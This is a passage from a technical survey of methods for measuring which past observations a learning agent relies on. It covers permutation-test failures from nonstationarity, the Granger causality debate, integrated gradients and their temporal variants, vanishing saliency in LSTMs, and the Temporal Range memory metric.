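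The usual permutation test makes this problem worse. It creates comparison data, called surrogates, by shuffling one series over the whole log. The shuffled series is 1 with probability 0.5 throughout, so its mutual information with the other series is close to 0, and the 0.32 bits measured in the original log looks highly significant. A longer log makes it look even more significant.

Another common surrogate, the circular time shift, slides one series along and wraps its end around to the start. This preserves most of the order within the series, but a shift of a tenth of the log's length reduces the 0.32 bits to about 0.11, and a shift of a quarter reduces it to 0. Only shifts near zero or near half the log come close to the original value, so that value still looks exceptional. Shuffling separately within each half fixes this, because the surrogates then have the same change from 0.9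 to 0.1 as the data. They also give about 0.32 bits, so the original value no longer looks unusual.

### Learners that never met

Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this error occurs with learning agents in two games. The first was a public goods game, a social dilemma in which each player cooperates or defects. The second was a congestion game, in which players raced along a corridor and the payoff depended on how many arrived together. The agents used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. They chose at random at first, and their rate of random exploration fell to 2% by round 7,823 of 12,000.

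For each of 100 seeds, the experimenters trained six separate runs and formed 20 ordered pairs of learners from different runs. The two learners in a pair had never shared a game, so neither could have influenced the other. A correct test at the 5% level should flag about 5% of the pairs. One-lag transfer entropy with 200 shuffled surrogates flagged all 2,000 pairs in the public goods game and 1,999 of 2,000 in the congestion game.

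Further experiments traced the cause to changes in behaviour over time. With windows of 4,000 rounds from the public goods game, the false positive rate was 99.5% early in training, 6.6% in the middle and 3.05% at the end, so log length wasn't responsible. The learners didn't have to change in step either, since the rate stayed at 100% when each had its own schedule for reducing exploration. With exploration held constant from the start, the rate fell but was still 23.5%, probably because learning itself changes behaviour. For deep Q-networks, which replace the table of estimates with a neural network, it was still 44.0%. Simulated coin flips produced the same failure without any agents. Coins whose bias drifted gave 100% false positives, while coins with the same overall frequency of heads and no drift gave 5.8%.

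Ignoring small values doesn't solve the problem either. The false links in the public goods game had a median transfer entropy of about 0.012 bits, and their values overlapped with those of the real links between agents that did play together. A threshold high enough to remove every false link would also have removed 21.7% of the real ones.

Papadopoulos and Psannis then compared treatments. Exclusion discards the first 8,000 rounds, when exploration is still falling. Block shuffling keeps the whole log, divides it into 32 blocks of 375 rounds, and shuffles only within each block. Conditioning on time uses the same blocks and adds the block number to the variables that transfer entropy conditions on. The last column of the table shows how often each treatment detected a weak link that the experimenters had inserted, in a smaller set of 200 pairs.

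| Treatment | False positives: public goods, one learner | Public goods, four learners | Congestion, four learners | Weak real links detected (public goods, one learner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00% | – | 99.95% | 100% |
| Circular time shift | 100% | – | 98.2% | – |
| Exclusion | 3.05% | 8.20% | 11.8% | 48.5% |
| Conditioning on time | 5.05% | 20.25% | 8.55% | 58.0% |
| Block shuffling | 5.25% | 9.80% | 5.50% | 82.5% |

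Block shuffling was the only treatment that kept the false positive rate to about 5% in both of the original games. But each run of the public goods game paired one learner with a player that always defected, while the congestion game had four learners. When the experimenters put four learners into the public goods game, every treatment failed. Exclusion did best there, though not significantly better than block shuffling. Under exclusion, most of the apparent difference between the games came from the number of learners. Papadopoulos and Psannis don't know why the false positive rate stays high with four learners. After exclusion, only 43.7% of the four-learner public goods series passed a standard stationarity test, compared with 95.7% with one learner. But the congestion series passed more often than the four-learner public goods series, at 56.8%, and still had more false positives, so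 researchers can't use the test to predict which setting is safe.

To create the weak links in the table, the experimenters gave the target's action a 4% chance of being replaced by the other learner's previous action. The untreated test detected every such link, but it also reported a link in every pair that had none, so its perfect score is uninformative. When the chance was 2%, which made the link about 0.0004 bits, each of the three working treatments found fewer than half of the links. A negative result from 12,000 rounds is therefore weak evidence that an influence is absent.

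Block shuffling can also miss slow influences, which matters for memory. In another experiment, where the influence came from agents whose tendency to cooperate declined slowly over the run, exclusion detected it in 57.5% of pairs and block shuffling in only 43.2%. Shuffling within a block preserves slow trends, so a real influence that acts through a slow trend also appears in the surrogates, and the test doesn't count it as influence. An agent that reads an instruction once and follows it for thousands of steps would exert that kind of influence. Shorter blocks make the problem worse, but blocks that are too long no longer control for drift. When Papadopoulos and Psannis simulated behaviour that changed noticeably within a block, false positives under block shuffling rose to 31.75%. Choosing a block length therefore requires some idea of how fast the agent's behaviour changes. All of these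 tests also used a lag of one step, and the error rates could be different for observations hundreds of steps old.

A single log can also be tested without shuffling. In *The Dynamic Generalized Covariance Measure for Conditional Independence Testing*, Wieck-Sosa, Haddad and Ramdas (2025) predict both variables from the conditioning variables, using regressions that can change over time. They then multiply the two prediction errors at each step. If the variables are conditionally independent, the products should average close to zero. They use simulated random noise to estimate how far chance alone would move the average from zero. They prove that, with a large enough sample, false positives stay at the chosen rate, provided the regressions track the changes accurately.

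The method detects only dependence that makes the two errors rise and fall together on average. In the exclusive-or variant, the products of the errors cancel even after conditioning on the second cue, because that cue reverses the direction of the first cue's effect. Transforming the variables first can help, but the investigator has to choose the transformation without looking at the test data. Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable, because no test of conditional independence can work without further assumptions, as Shah and Peters proved in 2020.

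### The dispute over Granger analysis in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have used Granger causality on brain recordings for years, and have disagreed about what it measures. In *A study of problems encountered in Granger causality analysis from a neuroscience perspective* (2017), Stokes and Purdon argued that Granger causality estimates can be severely biased or vary widely between samples. They also pointed out that the measure doesn't depend on the internal dynamics of the receiving series, so they thought it couldn't explain how effects come about.

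The bias arises from fitting the restricted and full regressions separately. Even when a few lags describe the whole system exactly, describing the receiving series from its own past alone usually takes infinitely many. A restricted regression with few lags is therefore biased, and adding lags makes its estimates noisier. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2017), in *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience*, replied that fitting only the full regression and calculating the restricted one from it already solved this problem. They tried this on one of Stokes and Purdon's examples, with 10,000 simulated samples of 500 observations each, and it removed the exaggerated bias and variance, leaving some ordinary sampling error.

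Other replies reached similar conclusions. *Granger-Geweke causality* (2018) used the same simulations and didn't find the claimed problems with proper estimation. *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality* reports that an updated method reduced or removed the pitfalls, but agrees that the name "causality" has caused confusion. So the criticism is correct about a procedure that some people still use, and an investigator who fits the two regressions separately to an agent's log should expect the same problems.

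The criticism about the receiver is harder to dismiss, because F can stay the same while the lasting effect of an observation changes. Consider an agent whose action follows aₜ = αaₜ₋₁ + βoₜ₋₁ + εₜ, where β is 1 and the observations and ε are independent noise with variance 1. The residual variance is 2 without the observations and 1 with them, so F is ln 2 whatever the value of α. Yet α determines how long each observation affects the agent. When α is 0, an observation affects only one action, but when α is 0.9, its effect fades slowly and the total over all later actions is ten times as large.

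Barnett and colleagues accept this independence and don't consider it a fault. They say Granger causality measures directed information flow between recorded signals, and an investigator who wants the mechanism should use a method that models it. They are right about what it measures, but reliance concerns what the agent would have done if an observation had been different, which is closer to what Stokes and Purdon wanted than to what Granger causality provides. Barnett and colleagues also list stationarity, nonlinearity and outside influences as unsolved problems, and these are the main problems in agent logs.

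The review *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* also lists noisy measurements, sampling that is too infrequent, and systems with little randomness as causes of misleading results. Trained agents often behave with little randomness, so their past actions may predict the next one so well that their observations add nothing to the prediction.

### A chip with known wiring

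Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried Granger causality on a system that engineers fully understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip with 3,510 transistors used in early home computers and game consoles, as it started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. To imitate brain recordings, they averaged transistor activity within five regions: two parts of the instruction decoder, and the status bits, registers and accumulator, which store values. They then tested each region's influence on the others while conditioning on the rest.

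The analysis correctly showed that the decoder affects the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator. But for Donkey Kong it also indicated communication between the two parts of the decoder, which work independently, and for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Jonas and Kording concluded that the method gave limited insight into how the processor works.

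The experimenters don't say what caused the errors. A shared cause could plausibly explain the false link, since a single clock drives the whole chip and both parts of the decoder respond to the same instructions. Averaging over regions could have hidden the real link that the analysis missed. The study was a demonstration on one chip and did not measure error rates, and the simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games. Still, the analysis got some links wrong even with complete and noiseless records, which most investigators of agents don't have.

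Intervening on the chip also gave an incomplete answer. Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time and found some that only one game needed. These transistors implement basic operations such as addition, which that game happened to need while starting up, so calling one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading.

### Replaying the agent from many seeds

An investigator with access to the agent can often freeze its weights and rerun it from many random seeds, each of which redraws the starting state of the world and every later chance event. The investigator can then pool over episodes rather than over time. This fully solves the problem for the two binary series. At any given step, each series has the same probability of being 1 in every run, so the mutual information across runs is 0. The time-varying measures in *Information theoretic measures of causal influences during transient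 neural events* apply this idea to short events in brain recordings, where behaviour changes too fast for pooling over time.

Papadopoulos and Psannis estimated transfer entropy for separately trained learners at each round, across 50 runs of the public goods game and 30 runs of the congestion game, then averaged over rounds. They made surrogates by taking the source series from a different run, so every series kept its own drift. The test flagged 1 of 30 unconnected pairs in the public goods game and 2 of 30 in the congestion game, while pooling over time flagged nearly all of them. Thirty pairs per game are too few to show whether this method is better than block shuffling, and each test needs dozens of runs.

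Averaging over repeated training runs describes the training method rather than any particular agent. Across 100 training seeds of the same configuration, the information that a learner's action carried about its current observation ranged from 0 to 0.918 bits. Finding out what one agent relies on requires freezing that agent and varying only its episodes.

Episodes must also be independent of one another. Minorics, Turkmen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Testing Granger Non-Causality in Panels with Cross-Sectional Dependencies* that the most widely used test for many parallel series fails without this independence. Their alternative method tests each series separately and combines the p-values, so it tolerates some dependence. It still assumes that each series is stationary and that there is no hidden common cause, including one that acts through another member of the group. An agent that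 keeps an external store from one episode to the next could easily break the last assumption, because a note from Monday can affect both what the agent looks at on Tuesday and what it does.

Comparing the same step across runs also helps only if the agent is in the same phase of its task at that step in each run. Suppose both series start at 0.9 in half of the runs and at 0.1 in the other half, and switch values midway. The data across runs at every step then contain the same mixture as the single log did over time, so the result is 0.32 bits again. Timing often varies like this in real tasks, since an agent may find the key at step 20 in one episode and at step 200 in another. Aligning the episodes at the moment the agent finds the key would help if the investigator knows that this is the event that matters.

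New seeds also reduce sampling error and, as long as the world varies, supply variation for an agent that acts deterministically. But they don't remove the correlation between the lamp and the turn, because the lamp still matches each new cue 90% of the time. After a million episodes, the lamp still carries 0.531 bits of information about the turn. To remove this correlation without including the cue in the analysis, the investigator has to set the lamp independently of the cue.

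## Integrated gradients across time

An investigator who has the agent's weights can measure the lamp's effect on the decision without waiting for the lamp to vary independently of the cue. The weights define a function from the history to the decision, and its gradient gives the rate at which the decision changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay the same. The investigator can compute this gradient from a single recorded episode. In the cue agent, the gradient of the turn with respect to the lamp is exactly 0 because the agent's calculation never uses the lamp, even though the lamp and the cue agree in 90% of episodes.

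The output has to vary smoothly, so investigators usually differentiate the probability of the chosen action, or the network's raw score for it, instead of the action itself. For a recurrent agent, the gradient of the output F at step n with respect to an observation at step k is a product with one factor for each step in between:

∂F/∂oₖ = ∂F/∂mₙ × ∂mₙ/∂mₙ₋₁ × … × ∂mₖ₊₁/∂mₖ × ∂mₖ/∂oₖ

One backward pass through the network gives this for every past observation at once. The calculation holds the recorded later observations and actions fixed, so it measures only direct effects. In the note variant, where the agent acts only on its written copy of the cue, the gradient reaches the note and the cue gets 0. The gradient usually can't continue back through the writing of the note, because choosing a word is a discrete step with no derivative.

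### Saturation and the path from a baseline

Gradients describe small changes, but reliance usually concerns large ones, such as a left cue becoming a right cue. Suppose an agent's probability of turning left is sigmoid(10x − 5), where the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the probability by 0.99, but the gradient at x = 1 is only about 0.07, which makes x seem to matter little. The function has saturated, meaning it is nearly flat at the actual input, x = 1. It rises mostly around x = 0.5, where the gradient is 2.5.

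Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to solve this problem. The method starts from a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for missing information, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance that each input moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

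The scores then satisfy a property called completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

With a baseline of 0, the single input in the sigmoid example gets the full 0.99. Integrated gradients also gives the same scores to two networks that compute the same function. It gives a score of 0 to any input that the function doesn't depend on, so the lamp still gets 0.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough for the scores to add up to within 5% of F(x) − F(x′), though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system built on an LSTM, a common recurrent network. They recommend checking the scores' total and using more points if it is too far off.

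Paths other than the straight line divide the same total differently. If the output is the smaller of two remembered signals, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both, integrated gradients gives the first signal all the credit, because it is the smaller one along the whole line. Averaging over the two orders in which the signals could be switched on gives each half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these answers somewhat subjective, though they prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that uniqueness results of this kind fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

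### What temporal integrated gradients measures

Temporal integrated gradients sounds like the right tool for an agent's memory. Enguehard (2023), in *Time Interpret*, a software library for explaining models of time series, defines it in three steps. The method cuts the sequence off at some step t, keeps every earlier point at its actual value, and moves only the last point from its baseline to its actual value:

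TIGₜᵢ = (xₜᵢ − x̄ₜᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, x̄ₜ + α(xₜ − x̄ₜ))/∂xₜᵢ dα

Here x̄ₜ is the baseline for step t, and i indexes the features observed at that step. The library then sums over the features and normalizes the result.

The sequence ends at t, so F is the model's output at t. An observation's score therefore measures its effect on the output at the step when it arrives, not on any later decision. To score the cue agent's cue, the method cuts the episode off after step 1, where the agent moves forward whatever it sees, so the cue gets 0. At the turn in step 10, the method varies only that step's observation. The cue has the same value in the input and the baseline, so the factor in front of its integral is 0, and temporal integrated gradients misses the only observation that the turn relies on.

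The method does this by design, which suits a hospital monitor that updates a patient's risk after each reading, since a doctor may well want to know how much the latest reading changed the current risk. The same library has a tool better suited to studying memory, Time Forward Tunnel, which applies any attribution method to the sequence up to each step. By default it keeps only the score of the last point, but it can also return a table with one score for each pair of input step and output step. If it uses ordinary integrated gradients, the entry for input step 1 and output step 10 estimates the cue's effect on the turn.

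### Fixing the output at the decision

The memory question needs the output to stay at the decision step n while the method varies an observation from an earlier step k:

Sₖᵢ = (oₖᵢ − ōₖᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂Fₙ(o₁, …, ōₖ + α(oₖ − ōₖ), …, oₙ)/∂oₖᵢ dα

Fₙ is the probability of the chosen action at step n, and every observation other than oₖ keeps its recorded value. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) describes the closest published method, which was designed for language models. It scores one word at a time and leaves the rest of the sentence intact, because moving all the words toward a baseline together can produce sentences with no clear meaning. For the cue agent, if a left cue is coded as 1 and the baseline is a right cue, coded as 0, the cue scores 1 in any episode where it pointed left.

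This variant's scores for the features of one observation sum to exactly Fₙ with the real observation minus Fₙ with the baseline in its place. An investigator can get that total without gradients by running the agent twice. The integral only adds a way to divide that total among the features, such as the pixels of an old camera frame. Replacing the observation is a simpler way to find which step mattered, and it also serves as a check on the gradients.

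Ordinary integrated gradients, which moves every input at once, can give a different answer. Let x and y be the two cues in the exclusive-or variant, coded as 0 or 1, and let the output be x + y − 2xy, which is 1 if the cues differ and 0 if they match. The gradient with respect to x is 1 − 2y. On the line from the baseline (0,0) to the input (1,1), y goes from 0 to 1, so this gradient goes from 1 to −1 and averages 0. The gradient with respect to y also averages 0, so both cues get a score of 0, although flipping either one would change the decision.

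Using more points along the line wouldn't change the scores, because 0 is the exact answer. The output is the same at the input and the baseline, so completeness requires the scores to add up to 0. The cues are interchangeable, so their scores must also be equal. Any method that satisfies completeness and gives interchangeable inputs equal scores will give both cues 0 here. Sundararajan and colleagues said in 2017 that they had not addressed interactions between inputs. Varying one cue at a time does detect the reliance. With y held at 1, the gradient with respect to x is −1 along the whole path, so each cue gets −1. However, this violates completeness, because the scores add up to −2 while the outputs differ by 0.

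When a cue is repeated, ordinary integrated gradients works better than varying one observation at a time. Suppose the agent stores two copies of a cue, and either is enough for it to turn correctly. Let x and y each be 1 if that copy is present and 0 if it is blank, and let the output be x + y − xy, where 0 is chance and 1 is a certain correct turn. Varying one copy while the other stays present gives each a score of 0, because the other copy still determines the turn. Ordinary integrated gradients gives each copy 0.5.

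### TIMING

Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, developed a method that falls between these two. They were concerned that moving a whole time series toward zero scales every point down together. This preserves the relations between points, so the gradients never show what happens when those relations break, and it produces faint versions of the series that the model never saw in training. TIMING instead moves part of the series and keeps the rest at its actual values. In each calculation, a random mask M marks the points to move, and the path is:

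α(M ⊙ x) + (1 − M) ⊙ x, with α going from 0 to 1

The symbol ⊙ means point-by-point multiplication. A point's score is its average integrated gradient over all masks that include it. Jang and colleagues first tried masks that choose each point independently (RandIG), and then masks that keep or remove continuous segments of the series. To save time, the software draws a new mask at each step along the path instead of computing a full integral for every mask. The output is always the model's final prediction, so the method addresses the memory question in a way that temporal integrated gradients does not.

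The table below gives the score of each input in the two examples, assuming that RandIG moves each input half the time.

| Example, at input (1,1) | Ordinary integrated gradients | One input at a time | RandIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or, x + y − 2xy | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Two copies, x + y − xy | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

RandIG detects the reliance in both cases. TIMING's segments would probably do worse on the exclusive-or agent. That agent's cues arrive at steps 1 and 2, so a segment that covers one would often cover the other, and the more often the two cues move together, the closer their scores get to 0.

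Jang and colleagues tested the method mainly on a single-layer recurrent network. To compute their own measure, cumulative prediction difference, they replaced the highest-scored points one at a time and added up the sizes of the changes in the prediction. On MIMIC-III, a set of intensive-care records used to predict whether patients die, TIMING scored 0.366 after 50 replacements, compared with 0.354 for the best version of RandIG, 0.342 for ordinary integrated gradients and 0.204 for Extrmask, which learns a mask for each series. TIMING and ordinary integrated gradients both had standard errors of 0.021, so their scores differ by about one standard error. The next table shows the results when they replaced 10% of the points with zeros.

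| Dataset | Ordinary integrated gradients | TIMING |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 0.549 | 0.597 |
| PAM (activity monitoring) | 0.573 | 0.602 |
| Boiler | 0.752 | 1.578 |
| Epilepsy | 0.054 | 0.060 |
| Wafer | 0.500 | 0.674 |
| Freezer | 0.405 | 0.409 |

The gains are modest except on Boiler and Wafer. Part of the advantage may come from the test, since TIMING moves points toward zero and the test replaces them with zero. When the experimenters used average values instead of zeros on MIMIC-III, TIMING's lead after 50 replacements shrank to 0.005 (0.177 against 0.172).

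The choice of measure matters even more in comparisons with learned masks. Older tests replace all the top points together and count how often the predicted class stays the same. By that standard, Extrmask did better than TIMING on MIMIC-III. Replacing the top 20% of points changed 6.8% of predictions for Extrmask and 2.5% for TIMING. Jang and colleagues reasonably object that points which push the prediction up and points which push it down cancel when they are replaced together, so the older tests favour methods that select points pushing in one direction. But they acknowledge that an ordering that alternates between the two kinds of points can inflate their own measure.

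On Switch-Feature, a synthetic dataset where the relevant points are known, TIMING scored 0.434 for recall (how many of the relevant points it found), while ContraLSP, another learned-mask method, scored 0.851. This suggests caution about treating a low attribution score from TIMING as proof that an old observation had no influence. It doesn't prove that TIMING missed what the model relied on, because a trained model may not use every relevant point. TIMING also doesn't satisfy completeness, so an investigator can't check its attribution scores by adding them up.

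### A memory that latches

An agent that has to keep one bit for a long time needs a memory that resists small disturbances. A simple example is hₜ = tanh(3hₜ₋₁), where tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. This memory has two stable values, about 0.995 and −0.995, which could stand for left and right. If noise moves the value slightly, the next few updates bring it back.

The same stability makes the gradient almost zero. At the stored value, one update multiplies a small change by about 0.0305, so five updates multiply it by about 0.00000003. If the stored value were near zero, each update would multiply the change by 3, and five updates would multiply it by 243. The gradient at the actual memory state therefore makes the agent appear to have forgotten the cue, even though its memory of the cue is at its most stable.

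Integrated gradients fixes this in theory. The integral along the path from a blank memory, h = 0, to the stored value is 0.995, the full change in the output. But almost all of that change happens very close to zero, so a sum with too few points misses it. The approximation that Sundararajan and colleagues give, which leaves out the baseline itself, produces a score of less than 0.001 with 20 points, about 0.10 with 100, and about 0.87 with 1,000. A sum that starts at the baseline and leaves out the last point overestimates the integral instead, giving about 12 with 20 points.

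*A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (2026) still used a sum this coarse. It ran integrated gradients with 20 points and a baseline of zero on models that recommend items from a user's past choices. That may be enough for those models, but only the completeness check can show it. The benchmark also converted the scores at each step into a single positive length and rescaled them for each user. The published scores therefore no longer have to add up to the change in the model's output, so the check has to be done before the conversion. Temporal integrated gradients has the same problem once the library has normalized its scores.

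### Fading saliency in recurrent networks

The saliency of an input is the size of the gradient with respect to it. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) showed in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* that saliency fades for early inputs in LSTMs. They gave the networks time series with 100 steps and 100 features. Each series consisted of random noise plus a box of higher or lower values that determined the correct class. The box came early (steps 0 to 30), in the middle (30 to 70) or late (70 to 100). They measured how well the saliency matched the box, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

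The middle box gives the clearest evidence. The LSTM classified 98.6% of those series correctly, which it could only have done by using the box, yet the match was 0.000. For the late box, the match was 0.019 and accuracy was 100%. The match for the early box was also 0.000, but this result is less informative because the LSTM was right only 53.4% of the time, which is roughly chance, so there was no reliance on the box to detect. The match also falls when gradients are small everywhere, as they would be in a saturated network, so timing alone doesn't explain the low values. But the saliency maps showed importance only in the last few steps.

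Ismail and colleagues traced the fading to the product of factors that carries the gradient back through the steps. *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024), a survey of recurrent models, gives a standard condition: long-term information vanishes if the largest eigenvalue of the recurrent weight matrix, roughly the most that one step can amplify a signal, is below 1. In an LSTM, once the terms with such matrices have died away, each remaining factor is approximately:

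∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁ ≈ oₜ ⊙ (1 − tanh²(cₜ)) ⊙ fₜ

Here cₜ is the cell state, where an LSTM stores information, and the output gate oₜ and forget gate fₜ are numbers between 0 and 1. A constant factor of 0.95 per step leaves less than 8% of the gradient after 50 steps. Along the cell state itself, though, the factor is just the forget gate, so a network that learns to keep this gate very close to 1 can preserve the gradient.

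The experimenters also ran tests on brain scans of people who performed a task and then rested. Networks trained only on the rest periods did no better than chance at identifying the task, so those periods held no useful information. Yet more than 70% of the inputs in the LSTM's top 10% by saliency came from the rest periods. Removing that top 10% lowered the LSTM's accuracy by only 2%.

To fix this, they let the network look at all earlier inputs again at each step, which shortens the gradient's path back to those inputs. The match rose to between 0.103 and 0.124 for all three boxes. But this produces a different network, and an investigator who needs to explain an existing agent can't change its architecture.

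*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) described a later, wider benchmark. It tested several attribution methods, including integrated gradients, on 70 synthetic datasets and reported only models with accuracy above 95%. For LSTMs, removing the inputs that the methods ranked highest did about as much damage as removing inputs in a random order. Across all the networks, the methods were better at finding the right time steps than the right features within a step. Time steps are more useful to an investigator who wants to know when an agent saw the information it is acting on, but the methods still performed poorly on LSTMs.

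The benchmark also introduced temporal saliency rescaling, which masks each time step, measures how much the whole saliency map changes, and then repeats this for features in the steps that mattered. This method raised a combined measure of precision and recall from 0.331 to 0.399 for a middle box and from 0.225 to 0.335 for a moving one, on one convolutional network, which processes the series with sliding filters. It needs a new saliency map for every masked step, so the computation grows quickly with the length of the history.

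Training can help too. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021) repeatedly masked the inputs with the smallest gradients and trained the network to keep its output the same. This removed the LSTM's bias toward late steps in a repeat of the box experiment. Across the ten kinds of dataset in the wider benchmark, however, it only raised the precision of integrated gradients on LSTMs from 0.083 below a random ranking to 0.024 below. With convolutional networks, precision was 0.291 above random.

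Newer recurrent models make it possible to trace predictions back to past inputs more directly. In a selective state-space model, the memory state is a sum of contributions from past inputs, and each update shrinks the older contributions by factors that depend on the current input. *READ* (2026) expands this sum at the point where a video classifier makes its prediction and traces the contributions back to parts of earlier frames. It needs only one forward pass and did about as well as methods that need much more computation. This approach suits information that the state carries forward, but if it treats the shrinking factors as fixed, it will miss an input that matters only because it made the model forget something else. All of these tests used classifiers, so they don't establish how far back gradients reach in a trained reinforcement-learning agent, which has to be measured on the agent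 itself.

### Correlated inputs, baselines and phases

Gradients avoid the confounding that distorts log statistics, because they are computed through the agent's calculation. Correlations during training can still affect which observations the agent learns to use. If the lamp had matched the cue in every training episode, agents that read the cue, the lamp or a mix of the two would all have earned the same reward. The random starting weights could then affect which of these agents training produced.

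*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) works through a case like this. In its data, the second input is always a fixed multiple of the first, x₂ = δx₁. One model computes βx₂, and another computes βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁). The bracketed term is always 0 in the data, so the two models always give the same output there. Integrated gradients and temporal integrated gradients both give x₁ a score of 0.00 in the first model and 0.20 in the second. The preprint counts this difference as an error, on the view that an explanation should depend only on how a model behaves on realistic data.

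The score of 0.20 is correct as a measure of reliance, because changing x₁ alone changes the second model's output, even if x₁ never changes alone in nature. An investigator looking for a hidden objective has good reason to care about such differences, since they could matter in situations that training didn't cover. Someone who only wants to describe the agent's ordinary behaviour could reasonably prefer the preprint's standard. The preprint's experiment can't show which gradient method is better, because all its models are linear, so their gradients are the same everywhere.

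The baseline has a large effect on the scores. An observation that equals its baseline always gets a score of 0, because the score is multiplied by the difference between the two. If the investigator codes left as 1 and right as 0 and uses a baseline of zero, the cue gets 1 in episodes with a left cue and 0 in episodes with a right cue, although every turn relies on it equally. One remedy is expected gradients, which averages the scores over baselines taken from data. *What Places an Action Boundary?* (2026) lists it among several newer designs. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the scores then add up to the output minus the mean output for the baselines. If the baselines are drawn equally from left and right cues, the cue's score for the turn the agent makes is 0.5 in every episode. In the exclusive-or example, drawing baselines from all four pairs of cues gives each cue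 −0.25 instead of 0.

Baselines taken from data reintroduce nonstationarity. If a feature averages 0.9 in the first phase of a task and 0.1 in the second, a baseline of 0.5 is typical of neither. A score for a decision in the second phase would then partly measure how that phase differs from the first. Drawing baselines from the same phase avoids this, if the investigator can tell where one phase ends.

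Intermediate inputs are also a problem. A cue halfway between left and right never occurs, so the network was never trained to respond sensibly to one. Its responses along the path affect how the total score is divided among the inputs, although the total itself depends only on the two ends. With text, the baseline can be unnatural too. Sundararajan and colleagues use a vector of zeros as the baseline for a word, and they acknowledge that it isn't a valid input but found that it works well. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) keeps the path near the vectors of real words, and Enguehard uses as the baseline the special mask symbol that many language models are trained with. Neither change guarantees that the agent could have encountered the sentence as a whole.

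Averaging scores can also hide reliance. In the exclusive-or variant, positive and negative scores cancel across episodes, which is also why the cue's total effect is 0. Averaging absolute values prevents this cancellation, but the average can still mislead when reliance changes between phases. If an agent relies on an instruction completely in one phase and not at all in the next, the average looks like moderate reliance throughout.

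An agent that is still learning adds another difficulty, because gradients describe one set of weights and the agent's weights keep changing. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) warns that explanations can become outdated as a system changes. Recalculating the scores for each saved version of the agent solves only part of the problem. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) argues that separate maps for two versions don't explain why behaviour shifted between them, and proposes explaining the change itself. For an agent's memory, that would mean scoring the same recorded history with the weights from before and after the shift, so that any difference in the scores comes from the agent and not from what it observed.

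## Measuring how far back trained agents look

Most of the evidence on gradients through time comes from classifiers, which give one answer at the end of a sequence. Two studies have applied gradients to trained reinforcement-learning agents, which act at every step. Both used tasks whose designers know which past observations an agent needs, so the gradient scores can be compared with a known answer. But an agent may use more or less history than its task requires.

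### Temporal Range

Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, reduce an agent's use of history to one number, which is meant to be the average number of steps it looks back. They take a window of T steps and compute how strongly the output at each step s responds to the observation at each earlier step t. Observations and outputs both consist of several numbers, so each of these gradients is a matrix, Jₛ,ₜ, and its norm ‖Jₛ,ₜ‖ measures its overall size. The weight of an observation is its average over all later outputs:

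wₜ = [1/(T − t)] × Σₛ ‖Jₛ,ₜ‖, with s going from t + 1 to T

Temporal Range is then the weighted average of the lags:

Temporal Range = Σₜ wₜ(T − t) / Σₜ wₜ

If the cue agent's turn is a smooth function of the cue, the agent scores 9 in a ten-step window. The only nonzero gradient is that of the turn at step 10 with respect to the cue at step 1, so all the weight falls on the cue, nine steps earlier.

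Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues justify the weighted average by proving that, for a linear function with one output, it is the only score that meets two conditions. A function that uses only the input from k steps ago must score k, and a combination of functions must score the average of its parts' scores, weighted by the parts' sizes. For other agents, they apply the formula to the gradients at the recorded history.

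When an agent's gradients aren't available, one option is to train a small network on the same task and score that instead. The score shows how much history the small network learns to use for the task. It can't reveal anything peculiar to the original agent, so it can't help find a hidden objective.

The experimenters trained four kinds of network: the LSTM; the GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM; LEM, a recurrent network designed to keep gradients stable over long sequences; and LinOSS, a state-space model whose memory oscillates. The tasks came from the benchmark introduced in *POPGym* (Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues, 2023). In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and sees everything it needs. Stateless CartPole hides the positions, and a third version also adds noise. In Repeat First, the agent has to keep reporting the first value it saw. In the copy task, it has to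 report at every step the value from k steps earlier, where k is 1, 3, 5 or 10.

Hiding information from an agent doesn't always force it to use memory. Morad and colleagues found that a memoryless network given only the current observation and the step number nearly solved the easy version of Stateless CartPole. The copy task is a better test of memory because neither the latest value nor the step number reveals an earlier value.

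### Scores on the copy task

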